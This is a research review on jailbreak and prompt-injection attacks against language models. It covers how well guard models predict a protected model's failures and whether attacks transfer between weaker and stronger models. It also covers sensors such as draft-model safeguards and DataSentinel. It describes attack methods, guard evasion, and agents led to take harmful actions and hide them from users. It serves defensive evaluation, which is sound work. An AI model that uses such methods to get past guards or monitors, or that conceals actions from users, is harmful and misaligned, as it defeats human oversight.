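Models often answer prompts that they have recognised as harmful. Mariaccia and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. The exact figures are uncertain because their chart also counts refusals of prompts that the model judged harmless. *Prefix Probing* (2025) describes a similar experiment with two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-8B. Each model judged a set of harmful prompts, then answered them with no extra safety instructions, and a separate automated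 check scored the answers. For about 5% of the harmful prompts, a model recognised the prompt as harmful but still gave a harmful answer. The prompts came from ordinary content moderation, so jailbreaks would presumably raise the figure.

How often a model identifies a harm but helps anyway depends heavily on the subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) scored open models on how well they identified a harm and how much harmful guidance they gave. They did both in 4% of cases about trafficking and 79% of cases about surveillance. Developers may intend some of this difference, since surveillance is often legal and trafficking never is.

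A model sometimes answers a request it can recognise as harmful because nothing has prompted it to check, though there seem to be other reasons too. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested how models respond when a user asks for a harmless task but supplies harmful material for it. Telling the models to check the material first sharply reduced harmful responses in all of them, to below 5% in several, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. A general model used as a guard always gets such an instruction, but an assistant usually doesn't. So the same model may catch an attack when used as a guard but obey it when used as an assistant.

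Other models detect the harm and comply anyway. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) classifies such failures in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In one type, the model identifies the risk, then recasts the request as a harmless question and answers that. In another, it identifies the content as harmful but provides it anyway, adding a warning.

A jailbreak may also interfere with refusal more than with recognition. In one example from *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B identified a jailbreak as harmful when acting as a judge but obeyed it when acting as an assistant. *HARC* (2026) hypothesizes that models have separate internal signals for harm and for refusal, and that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present.

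*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) offers some independent support for the idea that the signals are separate. It measured how harmful a prompt appeared in the internal activity of 15 open models, first at the end of the user's request and again just before the reply. The later reading closely followed each model's own decision to refuse. The earlier one had little to do with that decision when the comparison was limited to prompts that the other models refused equally often. If a jailbreak acts only on the later step, a guard could catch it every time, and that would still be no evidence that the protected model would refuse it.

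### Detection and compliance on the same prompts

The most direct evidence comes from *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026), which tested four guards and a protected model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, on the same 647 harmful requests. A language model rewrote each request in indirect, direct and blunt wording without changing what it asked for. Gemma responded to each version eight times, and a version counted as answered if at least one response complied. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. Karne set every guard to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

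Gemma answered 53% of the indirect requests overall. The table below gives the results for these requests. The last two columns are approximate and are calculated from the first two.

| Guard | Catches, if Gemma refuses | Catches, if Gemma answers | Gemma answers, if guard catches | Gemma answers, if guard misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 15% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 34% | 65% |
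| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 45% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 49% | 57% |

A miss by any of the four guards is weak evidence, since it raises the chance that Gemma answers from 53% to at most 65%. A catch by Llama Guard 3 is much better evidence, because it lowers the chance to 15%. But a catch by gpt-oss-safeguard, which caught the most requests, hardly changes the chance. When Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B as the protected model, gpt-oss-safeguard caught about the same share of the indirect requests that Qwen answered as of those that Qwen refused, so its verdict didn't help predict which of them Qwen would answer.

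The guards look like far better predictors when the three wordings are pooled, as happens with any mixture of easy and hard attacks. In the pooled data, the odds that Gemma answers are about 5 times as high when Qwen3Guard misses the request, compared with 1.6 times among the indirect requests alone.

Gemma probably wasn't just answering the milder requests, because the four guards together caught refused requests more often than answered ones in all eight categories of harm. Karne attributes the shared failures to wording instead. Gemma's internal measure of harm fell as the wording softened, and it was much lower for the requests that Gemma answered. In these cases Gemma was failing to recognise the harm, much as the guards were, rather than recognising it and answering anyway.

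An experiment on Qwen3Guard supports this explanation. Karne left the text of indirect requests unchanged but altered the guard's internal activity to resemble what a blunt request would produce. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered, up from 26%. A similar adjustment derived entirely from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. The guard was evidently responding to bluntness as well as to harm, and Gemma may have been too.

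This suggests that a guard's misses will best predict the protected model's failures when that model also fails to detect the harm. There is much less reason to expect a link when the protected model detects the harm and complies anyway.

Mishra and colleagues found a similar association across a wider range of attacks. They used 1,712 reworded harmful prompts, including jailbreaks and persuasive framings, and the median model refused 32% of them. Llama Guard 3, set to raise as many false alarms as each model did, caught about 40% overall. It caught only 19% of the prompts that the model answered, which implies that it caught roughly 80% of those the model refused. Even after they allowed for whether each prompt was harmful and how many other models refused it, a rise of one standard deviation in the guard's score nearly doubled the odds that the model would refuse.

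In most of those answers, though, the model didn't obey the attack. Mishra and colleagues used keyword matching to tell answers from refusals, and in an audit of 135 supposed answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Their figures therefore show that a guard can predict refusal, but they are much weaker evidence that it can predict harm. Karne's labels are more reliable because two human annotators confirmed them. For 86% of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

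How well a guard predicts the protected model also depends on how the guard was trained. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, then tested it on new requests. Its detection rate on the indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 89%. Gemma hadn't changed, but anyone using the old guard's misses to estimate Gemma's failures would have had to measure the relationship again.

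## Whether attacks carry over between weaker and stronger models

Researchers usually compare two models' weaknesses by finding attacks on one model (the source) and trying them on the other (the target). An attack that works on both has transferred. Nearly all of these studies compare models that answer requests or act on them, not guards that label them, so they don't account for the difference between a guard missing an attack and a model obeying one. They can still show whether a weaker model's failures predict a stronger model's when both have the same task.

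### What nested weaknesses would imply

In the detective-novel example, where the weaknesses were nested, the assistant failed 25% of the questions that the guard failed and none of the others.

That 25% is the stronger model's failure rate divided by the weaker model's (10% / 40%), so the more often the weaker model fails, the less well its failures predict the stronger model's. If the guard had failed on 90 of the 100 questions instead of 40, a failure would have raised the chance that the assistant also failed from 10% to only 11%. The assistant would still have resisted every question the guard resisted, but there would have been only 10 such questions.

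The two models' weaknesses could also be unrelated. With the same failure rates of 40% and 10%, the stronger model would then fail on 10% of attacks, whether or not the weaker one failed on them. Or the weaknesses could be fully shared, meaning both models fail on the same attacks. This requires equal failure rates, so the last row of the table assumes 10% for each.

| Weaknesses | Transfer from weaker to stronger | Transfer from stronger to weaker | Stronger model fails, if weaker resists |
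|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Unrelated | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Fully shared | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If testers try the same attacks on both models, the ratio of the two transfer rates always equals the ratio of the two failure rates, however much the weaknesses overlap. For example, if the weaker model fails four times as often, attacks transfer four times as well from the stronger model to the weaker as in the other direction, whether the weaknesses are nested or unrelated. A difference between the transfer rates is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the weaknesses are nested.

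A better test is whether nearly every attack that breaks the stronger model also breaks the weaker one. Another useful test compares attacks developed on different models against the same target. If the models' weaknesses were unrelated, the model an attack was developed on wouldn't affect how often it succeeded.

### From small open models to large closed ones

The belief that attackers can develop an attack on a small open model and then use it to break a large closed one comes largely from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). They used an automated search to find strings of text that made a model comply with harmful requests. The search needed access to the model's internals, which closed models don't allow, but Zou and colleagues reported that the strings also worked to "a notable degree" on models they could only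 send prompts to. If that were true in general, an attack that fooled a small guard would be a serious warning that the model behind it was vulnerable too.

Attacks transferred much less regularly in later tests. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried this kind of attack on 13 open models and got inconsistent results, which depended heavily on how developers had trained the target. Models that had learned safety from comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to break, even with strings developed directly on them. Those trained for safety by ordinary fine-tuning refused many plain harmful requests but were highly susceptible to the strings, so a model's refusals of plain requests are a poor guide to how well it resists attacks.

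Attacks don't transfer reliably to smaller models either. *JailBound* (2026) developed attacks on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and tried them on seven smaller models. Average success rates ranged from 24.0% to 50.2% and didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. Among Meta's Llama models, the rate was 50.2% at 1 billion parameters, 26.1% at 3 billion, 41.2% at 8 billion and 24.0% at 11 billion.

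*JailBound* also compared two ways of choosing attacks. Those tuned most aggressively to the source model worked on the seven smaller models 31% of the time on average, compared with 44.5% for the others. The paper suggests that the first group may have fitted the source model too closely. If so, attacks refined against a particular guard may be less likely than rougher ones to work on other models.

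Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) found in *ContextualJailbreak* that attacks developed on open models of 8, 20 and 70 billion parameters worked on a 120-billion-parameter model 2% to 24% of the time, while attacks developed on the larger model worked on the smaller ones 46% to 72% of the time.

### A public competition in prompt injection

The most detailed evidence on transfer comes from a competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

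In each of the 41 scenarios, an AI agent had a harmless job, such as checking a user's email, and the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. The participant had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep it from revealing this in its final answer. Software checked the action and a language model judged the answer. The organisers asked developers to switch off any separate filters, so the results describe the models alone.

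Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are low partly because they count every exploratory attempt. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but participants saw only anonymised model names.

To test transfer, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on all 13 models and two others, leaving out the computer-use scenarios for models that can't process images. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on its successor Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. The rate for Opus 4.5 falls below 2% without the attacks originally sampled from its own results.

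The results depended heavily on the source:

| Source of the attacks | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | at least 12% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

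These figures best fit nested weaknesses, where attacks that break Opus also break the other models. The fit is only rough, since 19% to 56% of the attacks that had broken Opus failed on each of the other models. The figures rule out fully shared weaknesses. They also rule out unrelated ones, because the success rate on Opus ranges from 0% to at least 12% depending on where the attacks came from.

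Some of those failures are probably noise, since the same attack often failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran it on a model it had already succeeded against. Others may still matter to a defender, because an agent that took the harmful action but told the user about it usually counted as having resisted. This happened often. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the rest of the success criteria in about 53% of those. The true overlap in harmful *actions* may therefore be closer to nesting than 44–81% suggests.

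Other features of the competition could have made the weaknesses look more nested than they are. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, so some of the attacks that broke Opus may have come from attacks already known to work elsewhere. One participant, for example, submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Each transfer rate from Opus is also uncertain by up to 15 percentage points either way, because it is based on only 44 attacks.

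The 0% is easy to misread too. It doesn't mean that nothing which breaks Qwen can break Opus, because somewhere between 44% and 81% of the attacks that broke Opus broke Qwen as well. What it describes is the attacks that people typically *find* when they work on Qwen. Someone attacking an easy model can stop at the first simple thing that works, while someone attacking a hard model has to keep going until they find something better. (And with only 276 attacks, the true rate could still be 1% or 2%.)

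An ordinary attack that fools a model like Qwen gives a defender almost no reason to worry about a model like Opus, but much more reason to worry about models closer to Qwen in resistance. Attacks that fooled Qwen worked on those models at least 25% of the time, about three times the highest success rate for ordinary attempts on any model in the competition.

Transfer may depend on more than the source model's resistance. Attacks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on Opus than attacks from GPT-5.1, although both source models were hard to break. Sonnet and Opus come from the same developer and the same generation, which could account for some of the difference.

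### Resistance is not the same as size

Qwen3 VL 235B was one of the easiest models to break in the transfer test, even though it is large, with 235 billion parameters. The competition therefore shows that attacks on vulnerable models rarely work on resistant ones, but not that attacks on small models rarely work on large ones.

General ability also doesn't reliably predict resistance to attacks. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to break, but the correlation was only −0.31 and could easily have arisen by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, attack success did fall as ability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0%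 for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus.

Jailbreak tests have produced similar results. In *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried 13 kinds of jailbreak on ten models. On average, DeepSeek-v3, which has more than 600 billion parameters, complied with 61.6% of the jailbreaks, while Llama 3 8B, which has about an eightieth as many parameters, complied with 41.6%.

The smaller model, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), was harder to break than Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025). They used the same kind of string as Zou and colleagues and generated 10,000 on each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. Strings from Llama worked better on Qwen than strings from Qwen did on Llama, where successes were so rare that the analysis couldn't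 identify what made a string transfer.

This asymmetry is only weak evidence of nesting, for the arithmetical reason given above. Qwen was easier to break, so strings from almost any source would work more often on it. The comparison also included strings that had never worked on the model they came from.

Ball and colleagues did find a possible reason why attacks on resistant models carry over. Models have a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. In all four models, the further an attack string moved the activity away from this pattern, the more likely it was to work on requests it hadn't been written for. The same was true when they used strings written for Llama on Qwen. Perhaps a string that shifts a resistant model's activity enough to make it comply usually shifts a vulnerable model's activity more than enough.

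In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) directly studied how model size affects robustness. They worked mostly with classifiers, which makes their results especially relevant to guards. They fine-tuned models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters to classify text, for example as spam or ordinary email, and then attacked them. They counted an attack only if the model had classified the text correctly beforehand, so that ordinary classification errors were not mistaken for vulnerability to attack.

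Larger classifiers were often, but not always, more resistant to attacks. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. These classifiers had no training against attacks. In a separate test of chat models with safety training, resistance rose steadily with size. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each training example.

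A guard can therefore be much smaller than the model it protects and still be harder to fool. If their weaknesses are roughly nested in that case, the inferences are reversed. An attack that fools the guard will probably fool the protected model too, but the guard's success against an attack is weak evidence about what the protected model would do. Using a guard's results to make predictions therefore requires knowing which model is easier to fool, and parameter counts are not enough to determine that.

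### Some kinds of attack transfer far better than others

Xu and colleagues also measured transfer for each of their 13 kinds of jailbreak. They developed prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) and tried them on three targets with 3 to 27 billion parameters. The average success rate on the targets was 43.4% for the most transferable kind and 3.7% for the least. A single transfer rate between two models is therefore an average that depends on which attacks the testers chose.

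Xu and colleagues also divided each success rate on the target by the corresponding rate on the source. A ratio of 1 means the attack worked equally well on both. Ten of the 13 kinds of attack averaged less than 1, so they usually worked less well on the target. The other three averaged 1.32, 1.34 and 2.62. Xu and colleagues suggest that these three did better on the targets because some source models were harder to break, so prompts that failed on the source could still succeed on the target.

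That is plausible, but DrAttack's 2.62 may mostly reflect how they calculated the average. The attack worked on only 2.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while its average success rate on the targets was 11.4%, more than four times as high. One source this resistant can raise the average ratio well above 1, even if the attack transfers poorly from the other three.

If vulnerabilities are nested, no kind of attack should succeed more often against the more resistant model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the older GPT-3.5 nearly fit this pattern. Attacks succeeded much less often against Claude on average (23.2%, compared with 59.2% for GPT-3.5), and Claude had the lower rate for 12 of the 13 kinds.

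### Attacks that only the stronger model can follow

The thirteenth kind of attack, which used ciphers, worked on Claude 42.5% of the time and on GPT-3.5 only 9.5% of the time. The attack doesn't adapt to its target, so both models presumably received the same prompts. If so, at least 33% of the prompts broke Claude but not GPT-3.5, which is incompatible with nesting, where every prompt that breaks Claude would also break GPT-3.5.

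A weaker model probably resists attacks written in cipher because it can't obey a request it can't read. Researchers reported in 2023 that the ability to read ciphers creates a new weakness, since a model may learn to understand a cipher without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it.

Comprehension can't fully explain the differences in compliance. OpenAI's o1-mini, also a fairly capable model, complied with only 0.5% of the cipher prompts, while Mistral 7B, a small and older model, complied with 68%, the highest rate of the ten models. Mistral is unlikely to be the best of them at reading ciphers. Its score may be high because the judge counted muddled answers as compliance, but that is a guess.

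Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, found signs of the same problem in jailbreaks more generally. They applied 11 kinds of jailbreak to 60 harmful questions and tested the resulting prompts on four Llama and eight GPT models. Newer models were generally harder to break, but attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller models' failure to follow the jailbreak's instructions. Given complicated, multi-step prompts, the smaller models often wrote something incoherent or irrelevant, while the larger models followed the instructions and gave the harmful answer.

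Huang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer fully addressed the original harmful question. A judge that counted any willing answer would have marked the small models' confused replies as successes and hidden the gap between small and large models. A useful follow-up would be to give small models harmless tasks with equally complicated instructions and see whether they fail at those too.

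The same thing may explain an odd result in *JailBound*, where attacks worked less often on the Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (35.5%) than on the one with 1.5 billion (49.8%). Howe and colleagues point to earlier work in which attacks that rely on a model's ability to learn from its prompt often worked better against larger models.

A weaker model can also resist an attack that breaks a stronger one for reasons unrelated to comprehension. In tests by Xu and colleagues, attacks on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max succeeded 35.1% of the time on average, more often than attacks on Claude. Yet one jailbreak, ReNeLLM, worked 79.5% of the time on Claude and never on Qwen2.5-Max. ReNeLLM adjusts its prompts to the target, so the two models may not have received the same text. Still, a gap this large suggests some specific protection, such as a filter in front of Qwen2.5-Max or training against prompts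 of that type. A guard trained on a well-known jailbreak might similarly catch every instance of it, but that wouldn't be evidence that a protected model without the same training would resist it too.

A guard with less computing power than the model it screens faces a theoretical limit on what it can detect. Suppose the model has enough computing power to decode certain messages but the guard doesn't, and that nobody can tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones without decoding them. The guard then can't do meaningfully better than chance on these messages, which means its detection rate can't noticeably exceed its false-positive rate. It can block all of them, including the harmless ones, or let harmful ones through.

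The second assumption holds for good encryption, but most disguises in real attacks leave traces that a guard can learn to recognise without decoding anything. The limit shows that some attacks could be invisible to every weaker guard, but it doesn't show that current attacks are invisible to them.

### When a weaker model's resistance is good evidence

This evidence best supports the inference that if an attack fails on a model that is easy to break, it will probably also fail on one that is hard to break.

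The competition results give a rough estimate of how strong this evidence is. Attacks that had broken Opus failed on each of the other models 19% to 56% of the time. No model in the competition had an attack success rate above 8.5%, so it seems reasonable to assume that a vulnerable model also resists at least 90% of the attempts that Opus resists. Under that assumption, when the vulnerable model resists an attack, the odds that the attack would break Opus fall by about 40% to 80% (a likelihood ratio of about 0.2 to 0.6). This is useful evidence, but it falls well short of the certainty that full nesting would give.

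Karne's results for guards vary even more. On the indirectly worded requests, the likelihood ratio of a catch was about 0.15 for Llama Guard 3 and about 0.87 for gpt-oss-safeguard. A rough tendency across many models may therefore not hold for a particular pair.

Conversely, a vulnerable model's failure is much weaker evidence that a resistant model will fail too, and its strength depends on the gap between the two. Qwen's failures were of almost no use in predicting Opus's, though failures helped a good deal in predicting those of a model with similar resistance.

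Even the better inference requires both models to understand the prompt, so it applies much better to ordinary language than to ciphers or long chains of instructions. It also assumes that the weaker model hasn't been trained specifically against the attack and that nobody has tuned the attack to either model.

A weaker model that can't understand a prompt can mislead testers about the stronger model if its job is to answer the prompt. It will probably produce something useless, which a tester will record as resistance, and the tester may then wrongly conclude that the stronger model is safe. A guard model, whose job is to label the prompt, is more likely to find nothing wrong and let it through, as most guards did with requests drawn in typed characters. The tester will record a miss, which doesn't suggest that the protected model is safe. A guard's catch is therefore less likely than a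 small model's harmless answer to result from a failure to understand the prompt.

That matters for defences such as the one in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), which rely on very small models' answers to incoming prompts.

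## Using a small model's failure as a warning

A defender can have a small model answer each incoming prompt, discard the answers, and treat a harmful answer as a warning. Unlike a guard, which lets an attack through when it is fooled, a small model used as a sensor in this way is useful only if attacks fool it.

In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues built a safeguard on this principle. Their work is probably the most direct test of whether a small model's failure is informative about a larger one.

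### How the safeguard works

1. A small "draft" model writes 20 answers to the incoming prompt.
2. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, reads the prompt together with each draft and labels it safe or unsafe.
3. If more than 15% of the drafts are unsafe (at least four of the 20), the safeguard blocks the prompt. Otherwise the prompt goes to the protected model, and nothing checks the answer.

The design also counts a refusal by the draft model as a sign of a harmful prompt, so the alarm can go off whether the small model resists or fails. Cai and colleagues don't report how many alarms came from refusals.

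The main attraction is speed. A guard that reads the protected model's answer has to wait for it, which took up to 8.8 seconds with one large model and over 334 seconds with another. The draft method caught attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. (This saves time only on attacks, since a harmless prompt still needs a full answer.)

The test used 50 harmful requests, three large models and six small ones with between 125 million and 1 billion parameters. Three automated methods turned the requests into about 30,000 attack prompts aimed at the large models. GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced, adds a string of text to the request. AutoDAN evolves human-written jailbreak templates, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt. Many of the prompts are successive versions of the same 50 requests, so they are less varied than 30,000 independent prompts would be.

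### Results

GCG attacks often worked on the small models too. Their transfer rate reached 0.88 and was highest for the two smallest and oldest designs, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, and much lower for the two SmolLM2 models. Transfer rates for AutoDAN attacks peaked at 0.53, and most were below 0.2.

The safeguard's benefit followed the same pattern. With OPT-125M as the draft model, missed attacks fell by an average of 57% for GCG and 7.74% for AutoDAN, compared with Llama Guard 2 given only the prompt. Both setups used the same classifier, so a better classifier can't explain the improvement. Accuracy on harmless prompts was 98% with or without drafts.

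Across the two methods, the average reduction was 32.4%, with a standard deviation of 32.9%. Compared with Llama Guard 2 reading the large model's actual answer, the average reduction was 17.4%, with a standard deviation of 44.7%. Both averages exclude PAIR. Six reductions between 0% and 100% that average 17.4% can't have a standard deviation above about 41%, so the draft method must have missed more attacks than the answer-reading guard in at least one of the six combinations of attack and large model. The draft method did consistently better with Llama 3, so it presumably did worse with one or both of the other two models.

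Most of the benefit was also against GCG attacks, which are fairly easy to spot because their strings usually look like gibberish. A filter that flags improbable text sometimes caught more attacks than the draft method, but it also flagged 12% of harmless prompts, so it isn't an obvious replacement.

### What the transfer rate counts

The formula for the transfer rate divides the number of attacks that worked on both the large and small models by the total number of attacks. An appendix instead describes it as the small model's failure rate on attacks that had already broken the large model, which can be a very different number. Under the formula, a rate of 0.2 could mean that 20% of the attacks worked on the large model and all of those also worked on the small one, or that all of the attacks worked on the large model and 20% worked on the small one.

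The low AutoDAN rates are therefore hard to interpret. For example, attacks developed on Phi-3-medium almost never transferred to some small models, but perhaps they rarely worked on Phi-3-medium either.

The high rates can't show that the small model's failure predicts the large model's, because the large model rarely refused. If 88% of attacks worked on both models, and each rate is based on one final prompt for each of the 50 requests, the large model refused at most six. That is far too few to tell whether the small model fails less often when the large one refuses, as it would have to if its failures were a useful warning.

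Results for individual subjects are ambiguous in the same way. Requests about violence transferred to OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M at rates of 0.70 to 0.90 when the attacks came from Llama 3 or Phi-3, but often below 0.20 when they came from Qwen1.5-72B. The requests and the small models were the same, so either the wording of the attacks mattered a great deal or Qwen1.5-72B obeyed fewer of them, and a joint rate can't show which.

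### Did the attack fool the small model?

OPT-125M is a text predictor from 2022 with no safety training, and SmolLM-135M has little or none. A model like that may answer any harmful request, with or without a jailbreak. If so, its harmful draft shows only that the request was harmful, not that the jailbreak worked. The control for this is to send the small models the same requests without the jailbreak.

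Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, supply something close to this control. They tested 59 small models on 70 harmful questions, asked plainly and with 11 kinds of jailbreak. More than a third of the models answered over half of the plain questions. The 59 included chat versions of five of the six small models in the draft-model study:

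| Small model | Obeys plain request | Obeys GCG attack | Obeys AutoDAN attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 48.6% | 40.0% | 1.4% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 47.1% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 52.9% | 58.6% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.4% | 42.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.9% | 55.7% | 58.6% |

SmolLM-135M complied with GCG attacks no more often than with plain requests, even though Wang and colleagues had tuned the attacks on that model. When it gives a harmful answer to a GCG prompt, the request alone would often have produced one. Qwen2.5-0.5B's failures are a better warning. It refused most plain requests and complied with most attacks, so a harmful draft from it is a fairly good sign that something in the prompt has defeated its safety training. GCG attacks on the large models transferred to Qwen2.5-0.5B at moderate rates, so some of what Cai and colleagues measured was probably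 real transfer.

Willingness to answer plain requests can't be the whole explanation. The SmolLM2 models answered about as many plain requests as SmolLM-135M, but far fewer attacks transferred to them. It is hard to say why, because the two studies used different requests and judges, and perhaps different versions of the models.

Cai and colleagues' data also fit the idea that the small models were mostly responding to the request rather than to GCG's string. GCG improves the string over many rounds, but the transfer rate was already high in the first rounds and didn't consistently rise or fall afterwards. If the string were what carried over from the large model to the small ones, the rate should have climbed as the string improved.

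If the rate counts joint success, the large models must also have been giving harmful answers almost from the start, which is surprising for models with safety training. They may have been easy to break in this setup, or the classifier may have been labelling answers unsafe because of the requests they came with. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found this bias in a leading guard, which was more likely to call an answer harmful when it was also given a harmful prompt, whether or not the answer was harmful. But Llama Guard 2 had missed many of these same attacks when it was given the prompts alone, so the prompts can't have pushed it very strongly towards an unsafe verdict. Pairing the attack prompts with harmless drafts would show how much of the signal comes from the drafts.

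### Distinguishable behaviour instead of reliable transfer

In partial reply, Cai and colleagues argue that the safeguard only needs the small model to respond differently to attacks than to harmless prompts, so attacks don't have to transfer reliably. Harmless prompts almost never led to unsafe drafts, while GCG attacks often led to at least a few.

The arithmetic supports them up to a point. Suppose that each draft has a 30% chance of being unsafe if the prompt is an attack and a 1% chance if it is harmless, and that the drafts are independent. Then at least four of the 20 drafts will be unsafe for 89% of attacks, but for only about four in every 100,000 harmless prompts. The safeguard would work very well even though most drafts were safe. If the chance for an attack were 10%, however, it would catch only 13% of attacks. Blocking a prompt after a single unsafe draft would raise that to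 88%, but would also block 18% of harmless prompts. (Real drafts of the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so 20 of them carry less information than this assumes.)

This is a good defence of the safeguard as a filter, which only has to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Blocking a harmful request that the protected model would have refused does no damage. But a safeguard could filter perfectly without helping to predict which attacks work on the protected model.

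Most malicious prompts don't lead to harmful answers. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers from seven models, and at least 93% of the answers to prompts labelled malicious were safe. If a small model failed on every malicious prompt like these, and each failure counted as a warning, at most 7% of the warnings would be followed by a harmful answer. To raise that share, the small model would have to fail more often on the attacks that the protected model obeys than on those it refuses.

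The same paper suggests another way to get an early warning, which is to have the guard read the start of the protected model's own answer. It reports results for guards fine-tuned to recognise unsafe exchanges, scored on a scale where 1 is perfect. They scored up to 0.885 with the full answer, but only 0.05 to 0.51 with the prompt alone. After about a third of the answer, they reached 85% to 95% of their full-answer score. Waiting for part of the answer takes longer than reading a small model's drafts, but it doesn't require assuming that the small model and the protected model fail on the same prompts.

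The evidence that attacks can be distinguished from harmless prompts is also rather narrow. The comparison of unsafe drafts used only GCG attacks, the kind that transferred best. The harmless prompts were ordinary questions about writing, reasoning and general knowledge. They included no harmless requests worded like attacks, which caused many false alarms in BELLS-O. A draft model without safety training might also create false alarms. For example, it could give a dangerous answer to a legitimate question about drug doses that the protected model would answer carefully.

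### A sensor trained to be easier to fool

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of a sensor further to detect prompt injections. It gives a model the text to be checked, but tells the model to ignore that text and repeat a secret string. If the string is missing from the output, the model has presumably followed an instruction hidden in the text, so DataSentinel flags the text.

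An unmodified model used in this way wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts on some tasks and missed up to 21% of computer-optimised injections. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model to be *more* vulnerable to injections, while still repeating the string when the text was clean. In their tests, false positives fell to nearly zero and misses to at most 7%. The same training would ruin an assistant, or any guard that has to follow its own instructions while reading hostile text.

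A small model used as a warning sensor should fail on every attack that could break the protected model and on nothing harmless. It would meet the first requirement if it shared all of the protected model's weaknesses. A guard with the same weaknesses would add no protection, since every attack that broke the protected model would also get past the guard.

Later tests of DataSentinel show that both halves are hard to achieve. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), which covers attacks on web-browsing agents, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 98.4% depending on the kind of attack. Detectors in that benchmark generally did well on injections that contained explicit instructions. An injection without one may give the model nothing to follow, in which case DataSentinel does not detect it.

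False alarms are just as serious a problem. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested DataSentinel on documents of thousands of words or more. It wrongly flagged 54% of harmless code reviews, 77% of email threads, 99% of résumés and 100% of academic papers. The extra vulnerability doesn't seem to be the cause, because the version with an unmodified model flagged every harmless document of all four types. More likely, the models lost track of the string in so much text. A small model's failure is good evidence of an attack only if the model rarely fails without one, and small models can fail for many other reasons.

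### Attackers who know about the sensor

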